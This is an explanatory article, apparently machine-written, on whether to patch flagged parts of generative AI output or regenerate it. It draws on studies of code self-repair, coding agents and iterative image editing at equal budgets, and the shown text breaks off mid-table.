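# Patching flagged parts of an AI output versus regenerating the whole output

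## What do patching and regenerating each keep, and what do they discard?

Generative AI systems often produce output with a single fault, such as a false date in a report or a bug that makes a program fail one of its tests. Software that detects the fault can repair the faulty part and keep the rest, or it can discard the whole output and generate another. There are also several options in between. All of these are forms of what *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls test-time scaling, in which an unchanged model gives better results because it uses more computation on the case at hand.

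### Generate, check, flag, respond

A model generates an output and an evaluator checks it. The evaluator can be a suite of software tests, a program that analyses code without running it, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. If the evaluator finds a fault, it flags the faulty part and the system produces a new output for it to check. This repeats until an output passes or the budget runs out.

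*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop with three components. A language model turns a request *x* into an output *ŷ*, a critic takes *x* and *ŷ* and returns feedback *c*, and a refiner takes *x*, *ŷ* and *c* and returns a repaired output. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting factual errors in long answers, uses the same scheme. The scheme doesn't limit how much of *ŷ* the refiner may change, so the refiner could alter one word or write a new page, and the published literature calls both "repair".

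The evaluator's feedback limits what the system can do next. A bare "fail" gives no location, so there is nothing to patch. A numerical score lets the system rank several outputs, though Pan and colleagues observe that it contains little of the detail needed for a correction. A marked span shows where to patch, and a written explanation can add what is wrong with the span and what should replace it. A failed software test falls between these cases because it provides the input, the expected result and the actual result, which describe a symptom but may not identify the faulty line.

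Flags can also be wrong. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. Their system splits a suspect answer into single claims and has a language model score each one against the source. Among the 6,921 claims they could match to human annotations, the checker caught 86% of those marked as unsupported, but 1,549 of its 2,584 flags fell on claims that the annotators had not marked. Acting on every flag would alter more sound claims than faulty ones.

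### The possible responses

A patch changes only the flagged part and leaves everything else unchanged. It can delete the flagged span, replace it with text from a trusted source, or have a model rewrite it. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried all three on a claim in a news summary that gave a woman's arrest date, which was not in the source, and her possible 15-year sentence, which was. Deletion removed both facts. Replacement inserted the source's sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced a shorter claim that dropped the date and kept the 15 years.

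Backtracking keeps the output up to a chosen point before the fault and regenerates everything after that point. In a revision, a model is given the failed attempt, and usually the complaint about it, and rewrites the whole output. In a fresh attempt, also called resampling, a model generates the whole output again from the original request, without being given the failed attempt.

| Response | What stays | What the model sees | What can change |
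|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the span (patch) | Everything outside the span | Nothing, since no generation takes place | The span goes, along with anything sound inside it |
| Replace the span (patch) | Everything outside the span | Often nothing, since software can copy the new text from a source | The span |
| Rewrite the span (patch) | Everything outside the span | The span, usually with the complaint, the source or the surrounding text | The span, which may acquire a new error |
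| Backtrack | Everything before the chosen point | The request and the part that stays | Everything after the chosen point, sound or faulty |
| Revise the whole | Nothing for certain, though the model may copy much of it | The request, the failed attempt and usually the complaint | Anything |
| Make a fresh attempt | Nothing | The original request | Everything |

Best-of-N extends the last row: the system generates N outputs independently and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest.

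Much of the research on "self-repair" in programming tests revision. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023), a model writes a program and the system runs the tests. If the program fails, a model explains the failure, and a model then writes a corrected program based on the specification, the failed program, the error message and the explanation. The procedure does not prevent changes to lines that were already correct.

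A true patch to code must follow a format, such as a list of lines to remove and lines to add, and errors in that format can make the patch fail. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) compared patches with whole-file output for repairing software that no longer built after a move from one type of processor to another. Patches took less time and fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). But for moves in one direction, almost all the models repaired more builds by writing out the whole file. According to the paper, a plausible cause is that any mistake in the patch format can prevent the tools from reading the patch.

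The case for backtracking is that a complete restart discards sound text. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, give the example of a model that writes pages of accurate code and then one offensive comment. They trained models to stop mid-output, mark the offending passage, replace it and carry on. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea on a smaller scale, to the commands a model sends to other software. When a command breaks a rule, the system goes back to the last valid piece, such as one argument, and generates from there.

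*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how many model calls can be saved in a deliberately simple case. A model writes a string of *D* digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. A fresh attempt takes *D* calls and succeeds with probability 1/2^*D*, so regenerating the whole string until it is acceptable takes 2^*D* × *D* calls on average. If an evaluator instead checks each digit as it appears and the system discards only bad digits, each position takes two calls on average, or 2*D* in all. For ten digits, the averages are 10,240 calls and 20 calls. The saving depends on an evaluator that can tell, without error, whether an unfinished output can still become acceptable, and Botta and colleagues note that real evaluators fall short of this.

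The distinction between revisions and fresh attempts is less sharp than the table suggests, because some retries give the model part of the record of a failure and so fall between the two. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave a coding agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) five kinds of retry. One reused the prompt unchanged, which makes it a fresh attempt. The other four added a shortened transcript of the failure, a lesson written by the same model, an automatic digest of failing tests and error messages, or both the lesson and the digest. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies programs that control robots, includes a retry in which the model receives critiques of the failed program but not the program itself.

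Restarting an agent with a clean prompt removes the failed attempt from the model's context but does not undo its effects on the world. If the attempt deleted a file, the file is still missing. For this reason, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of an error from its lasting consequence, and the coding-agent study started every retry from the original workspace.

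### Why an early error spreads

Most language models write from left to right, and each token depends on everything before it, so a wrong statement becomes part of the text the model continues from. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using questions that invite an immediate yes or no. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and justified this with the false factorisation 13 × 745. In a separate session, it correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own justifications when it was shown them separately.

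This matters for patching because the second error was there to support the first. If an evaluator flags only the opening "no", a patch is likely to change it to "yes" and leave the false factorisation in place.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long factual answers from open Qwen3 models. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size even though larger models made fewer errors to begin with. Hard topics could produce such clusters even if one claim did not influence the next, so Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Better evidence that the influence is real comes from an experiment in which altering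 the model's word choices after a first error reduced later errors.

The same mechanism affects revisions, since the failed attempt comes before the new one in the prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve problems with and without incorrect draft solutions in the prompt. The drafts typically lowered performance by 10 to 20%, though the strongest models lost less. In most tests, a substantial loss remained even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. In programming, models can also nearly copy the failed code, which is called anchoring. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that 33 to 68% of small models' retries were nearly identical to the failed code when the prompt included it, compared with 2 to 14% when the prompt left it out.

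Some newer text models do not work strictly from left to right. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) describes one that can insert, delete and replace tokens anywhere in a draft. In one example, a stray word in the middle of a sentence has pushed the last word off the end. The model deletes the stray word and restores the missing one.

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and refine the whole picture jointly. A patch, which regenerates a masked region, therefore has surroundings on every side to match. Exceptions include the image generator in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) classes as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece.

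### An invented example

The following incident summary is invented. A model has written it from a maintenance log and the storage rules for a vaccine.

> (1) The cooling unit at the Harrow Street vaccine store failed. (2) The failure began on 3 March. (3) Staff moved the stock to a working refrigerator on 9 March. (4) The manufacturer allows the vaccine to stay uncooled for up to two days. (5) The stock is therefore unusable and should be destroyed.

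According to the log, the failure began on 8 March. The stock spent one day without cooling and is usable. The evaluator compares dates with the log, so it flags "3 March" but not sentence five, which contains no date.

Deleting sentence two removes the false date, but it also removes the fact a reader would need to question the order to destroy the stock, which remains. Changing the date to "8 March" makes sentence two true but makes the summary contradict itself. A model that rewrites sentence two can correct the date but add a cause for the failure that isn't in the log. All three patches leave sentence five unchanged.

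If the system backtracks to the end of sentence one, the model writes the other four again and can reach the right conclusion. It can also repeat the wrong date, or make a mistake in sentence three, which was correct. In a revision, the model has the whole summary and the complaint, which is enough to work out that sentence five must change too. But because it can see the old conclusion, it may correct the date and copy the rest. In a fresh attempt, the model sees neither the old date nor the old conclusion, but there is the ordinary risk of error in all five sentences. With best-of-N, the system might generate ten summaries and keep the one whose dates best match the log, which could still misapply the two-day limit.

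### Four grounds of comparison

Success rate means how often a method yields a correct output for the same effort. The effort must be equal because any second try has some chance of succeeding, whatever the method. Olausson and colleagues compare ten programs with one repair each against 20 independent programs, so that both use 20 samples. Counting tokens or time instead can change the result, because a short patch uses less of both than a full page.

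A revision can cause many collateral changes, which are unrequested changes to parts that nobody flagged. A patch by definition causes none, but it can still cause a regression, in which a property that held before the repair fails after it. For example, correcting the date in the vaccine summary made the summary inconsistent.

A fallible evaluator can accept a faulty output (a false pass), and every additional candidate is another opportunity for this to happen. If an evaluator accepts one faulty output in 20, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 independent faulty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This calculation does not cover repairs made in response to the evaluator's own complaints, because those repairs are not independent of the evaluator.

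Ease of verification depends on how much checking remains for whoever must vouch for the result. After a patch, a reviewer who trusted the rest of the old version can check only the changed words, but they must read a regenerated output in full. In the vaccine summary, a reviewer who checked only the patch would see the corrected date and miss the order to destroy usable stock.

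## For the same budget, does repair or a fresh attempt fix failing code more often?

Small models that write short functions fix more failures with fresh attempts than with repairs, and stronger models do about equally well with either. In a large codebase, a fresh attempt repeats all the earlier reading and searching, so keeping some of that work usually produces more successes on the same budget.

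Most of the "repairs" behind these findings revise a whole function rather than patch part of it. Agents that work on a repository (a project's full set of source files) edit files in place, but they choose which lines to change and aren't restricted to a flagged part.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers score generated code by running tests on it. Their standard measure is pass@k: if a model writes k separate programs for a problem, how likely is it that one or more of them will pass every test? To estimate it, they generate n programs (at least k), count the c programs that pass, and calculate:

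pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If 2 of 10 programs pass and k is 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 78%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that calculating pass@k directly from the pass rate consistently underestimates it. Here, the 20% pass rate would give 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

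Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, rises with k. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in two tries 51% of the time. A system that writes one draft and repairs it up to four times therefore has to beat pass@5 to show that repair works better than fresh attempts. Comparing it with pass@1 would credit the repairs with gains that come only from having more attempts.

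Repairing code can use more tokens than generating the same number of programs from scratch, because each repair needs a longer prompt and often a written explanation of the fault.

### The repair tree

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts at equal budgets, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. They structured each run as a "repair tree", in which several first drafts branch from the specification, and explanations and revisions branch from each failing draft. They compared a tree with 10 drafts and one revision of each against pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 independent drafts is correct.

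With GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, that tree's pass rate was 1.05 times the baseline, though half of its programs were fresh attempts. A tree with two drafts and ten revisions of each contains 22 programs, and its pass rate was 0.97 times pass@22. More drafts make it more likely that one is close enough to correct for a revision to fix it, while further revisions of the same draft added little.

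GPT-4 repaired its failing programs more often when people explained the faults. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of these programs, then had GPT-4 revise the programs using either those explanations or its own. The share of revisions that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations to 52.6% with the programmers'. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. This isn't an equal-budget comparison, because nobody recorded how long the programmers took.

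### Anchoring on a failed program

A revision differs from a fresh attempt in two ways: the model receives its failed program, and it receives information about the failure. Verma separated the two with a design borrowed from drug trials, in which a placebo shows how much of an effect comes from the treatment itself. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), and the benchmark was MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model wrote one program per task. If it failed, the model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

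- a fresh attempt from the original prompt
- the failed program with a bare notice that it was incorrect (the placebo)
- the failed program with the real test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual value
- the failed program and test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting

The last three are revisions. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

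| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Bare notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter row, the result depends on the baseline. Revising with test output scores 12.2 points higher than a single attempt, but fresh attempts score 18.3 points higher, so revision is 6.1 points worse than fresh attempts, the proper baseline. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between fresh attempts and revisions are not statistically significant.

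Fresh attempts also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The smallest model produced 63,000 tokens with fresh attempts, 129,000 when it revised with test output and 345,000 when it also wrote diagnoses. An equal token budget would therefore have widened the gap.

Compared with the bare notice, the test output did not significantly change the pass rate at any of the three model sizes (the differences were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points). The output came from the same tests that scored the result, so an overfitted patch, one that passes those tests but fails others, would have counted as a success. This flaw favours revisions, but the smaller models' revisions still did worse than fresh attempts.

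Verma's explanation is anchoring, in which the model nearly copies its failed program. This happened far more often when the prompt included that program. Small changes can't fix a program if its whole approach was wrong. Asking the model to diagnose the failure first cut the number of near-copies by roughly a third.

The harm seems to come from the model's own failed program, rather than from long prompts confusing small models. Verma lengthened the prompt for a first attempt by adding two solved programs from other tasks and found no effect on the pass rate, to within 3.5 points.

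Including the failed program hurt models with better first attempts less. Verma repeated the experiment with another company's DeepSeek-Coder models and a higher-precision copy of the smallest Qwen model. The weakest of the six configurations solved 20.1% of tasks at the first attempt and lost 13.8 points when its failed program was included with a bare notice. The strongest solved 70.9% and lost 1.9 points. Across all six, the correlation between first-attempt quality and the (negative) effect of including the program was 0.96. Six configurations is a small sample, and two use the same model, but the correlation is still about 0.92 without the weakest. A better first attempt is less harmful to copy, so Verma expects the penalty to disappear in models not much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model.

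### A study that favours repair

Three months earlier, Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about repair using stronger models. After each failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message, and wrote the function again, up to five attempts in all. These are revisions too. All seven models improved on their first attempts, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. That comparison gives the revisions credit for the extra attempts. For four of the models, however, Arimbur also generated five independent programs per problem:

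| Model | Solved by revision | Solved by fresh attempts | Tokens, revision | Tokens, fresh attempts | Tokens if fresh attempts stopped at a success (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 91,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 66,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 83,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 61,000 |

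Revision matched or beat fresh attempts for the three larger models, and it used 11 to 54% fewer tokens. The smallest model did better with fresh attempts. It also had the weakest first attempts, so the success rates fit Verma's trend.

The token saving is less convincing because the two methods followed different stopping rules. The revision loop ended as soon as a program passed, while the other method generated five programs per problem, even if the first was correct. A real system would test each fresh attempt and stop at the first success, as Verma's did.

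The last column of the table is a rough correction based on Arimbur's own figures. Llama 3.3 70B used 231,000 tokens for 820 fresh attempts, or about 282 each. Its revision loop needed 236 attempts in total. If fresh attempts had solved the problems in the same number of attempts, they would have used about 66,000 tokens, well below the 112,000 that revision used. This estimate is probably somewhat low, since problems that need many attempts may also need longer programs. Even so, the correction reverses the order for all four models. The same arithmetic suggests that one revision used about three times as many tokens as one fresh attempt, because its prompt was longer.

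Arimbur generated the revisions with no randomness and the fresh attempts with considerable randomness, so comparing their success rates mixes the effect of the error message with the effect of the sampling method. The differences are also small. Revision's lead with Llama 3.3 70B is four problems out of 164, or 2.4 percentage points, and in separate runs that model's first-attempt score varied from 81.1% to 84.1% on the same prompt.

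Arimbur's best evidence for revision comes from a test of different prompts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.3% of problems after two revisions when told to work out the cause of the error step by step, compared with 87.8% when given only the error. Five fresh attempts solved 90.9%, but without an instruction to reason step by step.

The success of revision also depended on the type of error. Across the models, revision fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, 66% of those caused by invalid syntax and only 45% of those in which the program ran but gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the word to fix, but after a wrong answer the model has to find the faulty reasoning by itself.

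The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that revision catches up with fresh attempts as models improve, and Verma's accounting of the budget is fairer. Settling the remaining disagreement would require running small and large models on the same problems, with the same randomness and stopping rule for both methods, and comparing success at equal token counts. A condition that tells the model only that its code failed would show whether strong models benefit from the error message itself. The problems would also have to be harder than HumanEval's, since the best models leave only about a dozen of those unsolved.

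### How success falls over repeated repairs

Repeated repair brings rapidly diminishing returns. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval and described the effectiveness of attempt t with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems the first draft solves, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so effectiveness halves in about 0.6 of an attempt and falls by 80% within two. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The curve fits most models well but fits three poorly, including GPT-4.

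The easy problems are solved first, so each later attempt faces a harder set, whichever method the system uses. A falling curve therefore does not prove that repair becomes less effective with repeated attempts. Verma found that about half of the total gain came in the first two retries, whether or not the model received its failed program. The first point on Adnan and Kuhn's curve is also a first draft, not a repair, so part of the drop reflects the difference between writing a program and fixing one.

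A second experiment gives better evidence. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, so that the model started again from the original problem. They did this when the curve predicted that effectiveness would have fallen by 50% or 80%. With the earlier restart, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also used fewer tokens. Seven of the nine models improved with both restart timings. The other two solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart but improved with the later one.

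This shows that mixing revisions with fresh starts can beat an unbroken series of revisions, but Adnan and Kuhn did not test the mixture against six fresh attempts.

Anchoring can even make repeated revision harmful. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, repeatedly revise its answers to reasoning problems, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When the model instead answered each problem several times independently and the most common answer was used, accuracy rose steadily.

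### Stronger models and whole repositories

Stronger models are less prone to anchoring. On one set of hard competition mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues found that adding one wrong draft to the prompt cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models in late 2025, fell less, from 87.5% to 81.7% and from 94.2% to 90.4% respectively. On another set, neither lost a full percentage point. These tasks were not code repairs, but the pattern matches Verma's.

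Fresh attempts also become much more expensive when the task is a change to a real software project, because an agent may read dozens of files and run many commands before it edits anything. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training such agents, gives this as the reason for dropping weak lines of work early instead of generating several complete runs and choosing among them. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes another method, which makes repeated sampling up to 17.4% cheaper with no loss of success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

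*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on frontier models. It gave ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 consecutive requests, each series in one real repository. Hidden tests checked every request. Agents that were not told about a failure repaired 8 to 30% of the newly failing tests while working on the next request. After one message that verification had failed and one round of repair, they fixed 28 to 60%. The average share of series that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%.

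In these repairs, the agent started from its own faulty code and could edit any file. When Cuadron and Gupta repeated the bare message to GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of failures repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once repaired about as many failures as three rounds of the bare message.

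That last result contrasts with Verma's, where test output helped no more than a bare notice. The models in the newer study are far stronger, which may explain the whole difference, though the size of the task probably matters too. A model can reread all of a short function, but in a repository, an agent can use the name of a failing test to work out where to look.

Cuadron and Gupta did not compare repair with fresh attempts at an equal budget, but their figures allow a rough comparison. A complete series took a median of 182 to 739 model calls, depending on the agent, and the repair rounds added 47 to 294 calls. Running each series eight times from the start raised the chance of at least one success to 71% on average, but took about eight times as many calls. Repair raised the success rate by 8 points with far fewer calls than a second run would take, though it also made agents more likely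 to break a test that had been passing.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that letting an agent run continue solved more issues, at a lower average cost, than restarting early in 216 of 224 configurations. The study used 147,002 recorded runs to work out what would have happened if a system had stopped some of them after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with a fresh run on the same issue. The stopped run and its replacement shared one token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens and a rule that stopped the less promising half of the runs, restarting reduced the share of issues solved from 46.2% to 41.5% in one combination of model and agent software, and from 28.7% to 20.7% in another.

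Those runs were unfinished, though, and had not yet failed any tests. The system stopped them because a statistical model predicted they would fail, and at 20,000 tokens such predictions were no better than chance at distinguishing good runs from bad ones on the same issue. The finding suggests caution about restarting early, but it doesn't show whether to repair or restart once a finished program has failed.

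An option between repair and a fresh attempt is to keep the edits but discard the conversation. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a small monitoring model predicted would fail, then restarted the same agent with an empty conversation. The agent could inspect the old edits and apply or ignore them. They chose this design because summaries of the failed run had anchored the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning.

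On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of issues without restarts, 66.8% with completely fresh restarts and 71.8% with restarts that had access to the old edits. Most of the difference came from false alarms, meaning runs that were stopped but would have succeeded. Completely fresh restarts failed on 27.5% of these runs, and restarts with the old edits failed on 8.8%. The budgets were not equal, because restarting with the old edits raised total token use by 43.8% and restarting completely fresh raised it by 18.2%.

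Cuadron and Gupta also tried keeping the old code and starting an empty conversation with no message about the failure, but this did not help. The agent still has the faulty code and no indication that anything is wrong with it.

In repositories, a fresh attempt can succeed more often than continuing a failing run if the restart comes at the right moment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed an agent many times from different points in failed runs to measure how its chance of success changed. They then looked for the point at which a new run with the remaining budget was more likely to succeed than the old one. Restarting there raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at the step that a leading language model had marked as the first mistake did not help. The measurement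 took an average of 331 resumed runs per failure, so it is not yet a practical way to decide when to restart.

The same experiments show how often the choice makes no difference. Shen and colleagues ran their main agent eight times on each of 150 issues. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. More fresh attempts add nothing on the 77 and are unlikely to solve the 28, where the agent probably needs information it doesn't have, such as the name of a failing test.

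For the issues in between, two further findings can guide how to divide a budget. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compares longer runs with a larger number of parallel runs that take the same total time. Extra steps within a run help most at first, and once that gain levels off, further improvement comes mainly from extra runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that when agents try to recover from their own errors, successful recoveries are much shorter than failed ones. An agent that has spent far longer on a repair than successful repairs usually take is probably working from a wrong diagnosis.

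## Is it better to edit a flawed image or generate a new one?

When a prompt asks for many things at once, editing a flawed image produces a fully correct picture more often than generating new ones with the same number of model calls. But most editors redraw the entire picture for every change, so the parts nobody asked to change gradually deteriorate. Limiting the edit to the faulty region prevents most of this damage, but only if the flag marks the right region, and current models often misplace it.

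### How a diffusion model fills in a masked region

To train a diffusion model, developers mix pictures with random noise and have the model learn to remove it. At noise level t, the mixture is:

x_t = √α_t × x₀ + √(1 − α_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and α_t runs from almost 1 (a nearly clean picture) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). If α_t is 0.25, each pixel keeps half its original value. To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt.

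Inpainting applies the same process to one region of an existing picture. A mask, m, has the value 1 where pixels may change and 0 everywhere else. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Editing on the Generative Manifold*, describe a common method:

1. Software adds noise to the original picture. More noise gives the model more freedom to change the masked region.
2. The model removes a little noise from the whole picture, guided by the prompt.
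3. Outside the mask, the software overwrites the result with the original picture, noised to the same level.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no noise remains.

Step 3 is x_t ← m × x_t + (1 − m) × x̃_t, where x̃_t is the noised original. This gives the model the true surroundings at every denoising step, so the new content can match them. The result is a patch because everything outside the mask ends up as the original. However, many models work on a compressed encoding of the picture, and decoding it alters fine detail everywhere. For an exact patch, the software also has to paste the original pixels back outside the mask afterwards.

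The drawback of keeping the surroundings fixed is that they can't adapt to the new content. If the model draws a hand in slightly warmer light than the wrist it joins, a visible seam remains at the edge of the mask. A softer method penalises changes outside the mask instead of forbidding them. Hu and colleagues note that this reduces unwanted changes but isn't guaranteed to prevent them all.

### Why many editors redraw the whole picture

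Most current image editors work without a mask. The user types an instruction such as "make the cooler green", and the model generates a new picture from the old one and the instruction. This is a revision because the model produces every pixel again, and the background stays the same only to the extent that the model has learned to copy it.

Redrawing the whole image is convenient and can fix things that a mask misses. In *Yuan*, Yu and Chan (2025) show examples of removal tools that erase an object but leave its shadow or reflection behind. An editor that redraws the whole scene can remove those too.

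Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Banana* that regenerating the whole image also wastes computation on unchanged regions and degrades their fine detail. Their system instead finds the target object, crops that area from the full-resolution picture, has a model edit only the crop, and blends the result into the original with a gradual transition at the edges to hide the seam.

They tested it on 96 editing sessions of three instructions each, using very large photographs. The system kept the background closer to the original than Nano Banana Pro, a Google editor, did working alone (0.84 against 0.72, where 1 means identical). But it followed instructions less well, scoring 0.849 against 0.911. Preservation scores need to be read alongside instruction scores, because an editor can preserve most of an image by changing very little. On another measure of background fidelity,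 an editor called ICEdit scored highest, but it scored only 0.595 for following instructions.

### Editing against fresh images on an equal budget

Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, compared the two approaches directly. Their system has four components. A generator makes the first picture from the prompt. A verifier, which is a model that takes both images and text, answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. A critic receives the picture and these answers, chooses an action and writes an instruction, and an editor carries it out. The critic has four actions:

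- Stop, if the picture is finished.
- Continue, which edits the current picture.
- Backtrack, which returns to the previous picture and edits that one. It undoes a bad edit, unlike backtracking in text, which keeps the first part of an output.
- Restart, which generates a new picture. This is nearly a fresh attempt, except that the generator also receives the critic's new instruction.

For a prompt about a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest, the critic's instruction to make the bird more "animated" led the editor to produce a cartoon. The critic then went back to the earlier picture and replaced that instruction with one for spread wings, which worked.

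The baseline was best-of-N, with the same verifier choosing the image. Each call to the generator or the editor counted as one unit. Both methods had 16 units per prompt for Qwen-Image, an open model, and 12 for two commercial models. Calls to the critic were not counted, so editing used somewhat more computation than its unit total reflects.

The main test, ConceptMix, accepts a picture only if every requested concept is right. With seven concepts in the prompt, the shares of fully correct pictures were:

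| Generator | Fresh images only | One run of edits | Two shorter runs of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.6% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Nano Banana | 55.4% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 51.3% | 58.9% | 61.9% |

With a single concept, there was little left to gain. Qwen-Image rose from 92.8% to 96.5% and Nano Banana stayed at 93.8%.

The benefit also depends on what the prompt asks for. On a second test, scored out of 100, Qwen-Image's score for placing objects in depth rose from 63.1 to 76.9. Its colour score stayed at 92.6, and its texture score fell from 96.2 to 95.8. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the model already handled colour and texture so well that the edits had nothing to fix.

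A system that edits an image until it passes the system's own verifier might produce one that doesn't match the prompt, so the choice of final judge is important. On ConceptMix, the final judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the critic and verifier were a lighter model from the same family, which may miss the same errors. The second test is more reassuring because its judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the gains were also large.

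People preferred the edited pictures too, by 58.7% to 41.3%, across 150 prompts with three raters for each pair. On the seven-concept prompts, the preference was only 54.7%, close enough to even that chance could explain it. Raters may have noticed flaws that a checklist of concepts leaves out.

In another experiment, also scored by human judges, GPT-Image-1.5 had to empty 56 cluttered scenes one object at a time. One method made four edits for each removal and kept the best. The other tried a removal, had the critic look for mistakes and unrequested changes, and retried with a better instruction. For instance, when an edit removed a small ladder but left its shadow, the next instruction was to remove both. The second method completed 43 scenes without a faulty step, compared with 36 for the first.

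### Why sixteen fresh images can all fail

Generating new images helps when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a complicated prompt can require more than a model can arrange in a single pass, in which case the chance of success is near zero however many images it generates.

Their figures support this. On a sample of prompts with five to seven concepts, Qwen-Image got everything right in 32.3% of single attempts. If every prompt had that chance, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 99.8% of the time. In practice, best-of-16 succeeded 52.1% of the time. The verifier must have picked the wrong image sometimes, but a gap this large suggests that many prompts were almost impossible to satisfy in one pass.

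Editing lets the system meet the requirements a few at a time. Suppose a prompt has seven requirements, and a new picture meets each of them half the time, independently. Only one picture in 128 meets all seven on average, so generating 16 pictures gives a 12% chance of success. Now suppose an editor can work on one unmet requirement at a time, succeeds half the time and never disturbs the others. The first picture misses 3.5 requirements on average, so the editor needs about seven calls. Editing takes fewer calls for the same reason as in Botta and colleagues' string of digits, where checking each position separately avoided starting again.

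Real editors and verifiers fall short of these assumptions. In one failure that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, the verifier didn't notice that a giraffe lacked the heart shape the prompt required. In another, the editor could not put a carrot in front of a pine tree despite a clear instruction.

They also tested different ways of dividing 16 calls on the same kind of prompts:

| Division of the budget | Fully correct |
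|---|---|
| 16 separate pictures | 52.1% |
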